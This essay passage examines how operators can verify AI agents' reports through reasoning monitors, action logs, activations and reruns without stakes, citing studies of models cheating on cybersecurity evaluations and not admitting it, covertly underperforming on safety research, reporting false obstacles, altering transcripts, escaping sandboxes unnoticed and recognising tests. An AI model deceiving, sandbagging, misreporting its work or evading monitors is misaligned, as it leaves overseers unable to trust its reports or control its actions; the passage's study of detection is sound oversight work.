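Sometimes an agent's reasoning directly shows that its report is false. In tests by AISI, Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than an earlier Claude model to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning. That is a bad sign for the model's honesty, but a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the output can notice the mismatch.

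An operator learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. AISI also ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Some models wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated, and others discussed whether it was cheating and went ahead. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, which makes the result more worrying for an operator who relies on asking.

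A model may not need to write down much of its reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in AISI's December tests GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Deciding to report a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.60 takes far less thought than solving such problems. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect written reasoning to become a weaker check as models grow more capable, though they base this on two measures that they call imperfect.

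AISI also had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Even if the monitor had caught all the remaining attempts, p would be 0.55, and a penalty would have to exceed 0.82b to deter. At 85% detection, a penalty above 0.18b would be enough. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

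Action logs are much better for checking an agent's claims about the past than its forecasts, because an agent can inflate a forecast in a proposal without taking any unusual action. If an agent reports three successful pilot experiments and the log contains one, the operator can tell the report is wrong without knowing the agent's motives. This check may be increasingly useful. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Many such obstacles would appear in the log.

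Activations can show something that neither an agent's actions nor its written reasoning does. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, activations pointed to an intent to mislead an automated checker, though no such intent appeared in the written reasoning, as akulakov recounts in *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*. Anthropic has since used activations more systematically. An AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test, and that this had shaped a concrete choice, in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures don't show in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. An operator examining a funding request would have the same problem, because the activations might show that the agent had winning in mind but not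 what it would have reported if it hadn't.

### Running the agent again with nothing at stake

A second run can help supply that missing figure. The operator returns the agent to the moment before its request, with the same weights, files and context, tells it that nothing depends on the answer, and compares the two reports. Headquarters cannot do this with a manager, who would remember the first forecast and the reasons for it. The neutral condition in the confidence experiment worked this way. OpenAI does something similar with longer tasks, restarting agents from recorded sessions while another model simulates their tools' responses.

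An operator learns little from one pair of runs. If an agent's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 and it exaggerates by 0.1, the operator needs 32 runs of each kind before the expected difference is twice its standard error. That many runs is practical when each produces a single number, but not when each is a month of research. An operator with many copies of the agent can pool their runs to estimate how much they exaggerate on average.

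Such a comparison has already revealed something that the logs did not show. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when working on safety research, reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks under two descriptions. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as AI capabilities work. The comparison did not show why Astra did worse on safety research. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Marcus Williams, who thought the model might find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly.

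To measure lobbying, the agent has to believe that the stakes are real in one run and absent in the other. AISI found that the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs in one test. Suppose an agent exaggerates by 0.2 when it believes that a grant depends on its report, and not at all when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share t of the runs with stakes, the operator will measure an average difference of

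0.2(1 − t)

With t at 0.96, that is 0.008, and the agent looks almost perfectly honest. This is the worst case, since an agent can consider the possibility and then dismiss it, or behave the same either way. The operator can't correct the figure by dividing by 0.04, because it doesn't know how often suspicion changed the report. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement of this kind between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test.

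Suspicion can also make agents look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They voiced suspicion of a test in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than the suspicion itself. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

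Hsu and Arnesen checked this and found that telling agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. An agent asked to restate its confidence might likewise guess that the operator wants modesty or decisiveness and adjust its answer. The test cases and real sessions were only roughly comparable, but the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. Comparisons with and without stakes may therefore still show which of two models exaggerates more, even if they get the amount wrong.

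An operator could reduce the problem by making both conditions real. In a random tenth of funding rounds, it could fix every agent's share in advance and tell the agents it had done so. They would be doing ordinary work either way, with no simulated tools to arouse suspicion. They might still doubt the announcement, though less if the operator had a record of keeping its word.

### When the log becomes a report

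Even with these gaps, an operator can see more than headquarters can, because no firm can read what a manager was thinking just before submitting a budget.

However, agents can sometimes shape their logs, as some did in the July incident by altering transcripts. Operators can prevent this by storing logs where agents can't alter them. A harder problem arises when operators use logs to help decide who gets compute, because an agent's written reasoning then becomes another report it can manipulate. Agents do seem to respond to readers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote markedly less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

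Training can produce the same result without the agent planning it. El and Zou's training reinforced the reasoning behind each winning message as well as the message itself, though their audience saw only the message. If judges also read the reasoning, and a developer trained the agent on their choices, training would favour whatever reasoning impressed the judges. Activations are less vulnerable to this because the agent does not write them for anyone, but a developer who trained a model to produce reassuring activations would make them unreliable as evidence too.

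Heavier penalties can weaken deterrence. If b is again 10 and the penalty is 10, the threshold is one half, so a detection rate of 60% is enough to deter. Doubling the penalty lowers the threshold to a third. But if agents then write less revealing reasoning and detection falls to 30%, the penalty no longer deters them.

A more cautious operator would use the reasoning only to decide what to check, and would base any penalty on the result. If an agent expresses doubt in its reasoning about a pilot result that it presents as certain in its proposal, the operator can repeat the pilot and penalise the agent only if the claim is false. Agents would still have some reason to leave doubts out of their reasoning, but less than if they could lose the grant for the doubts alone. Forecasts are harder to check, because the operator may have to fund the project to find out whether the forecast was honest.
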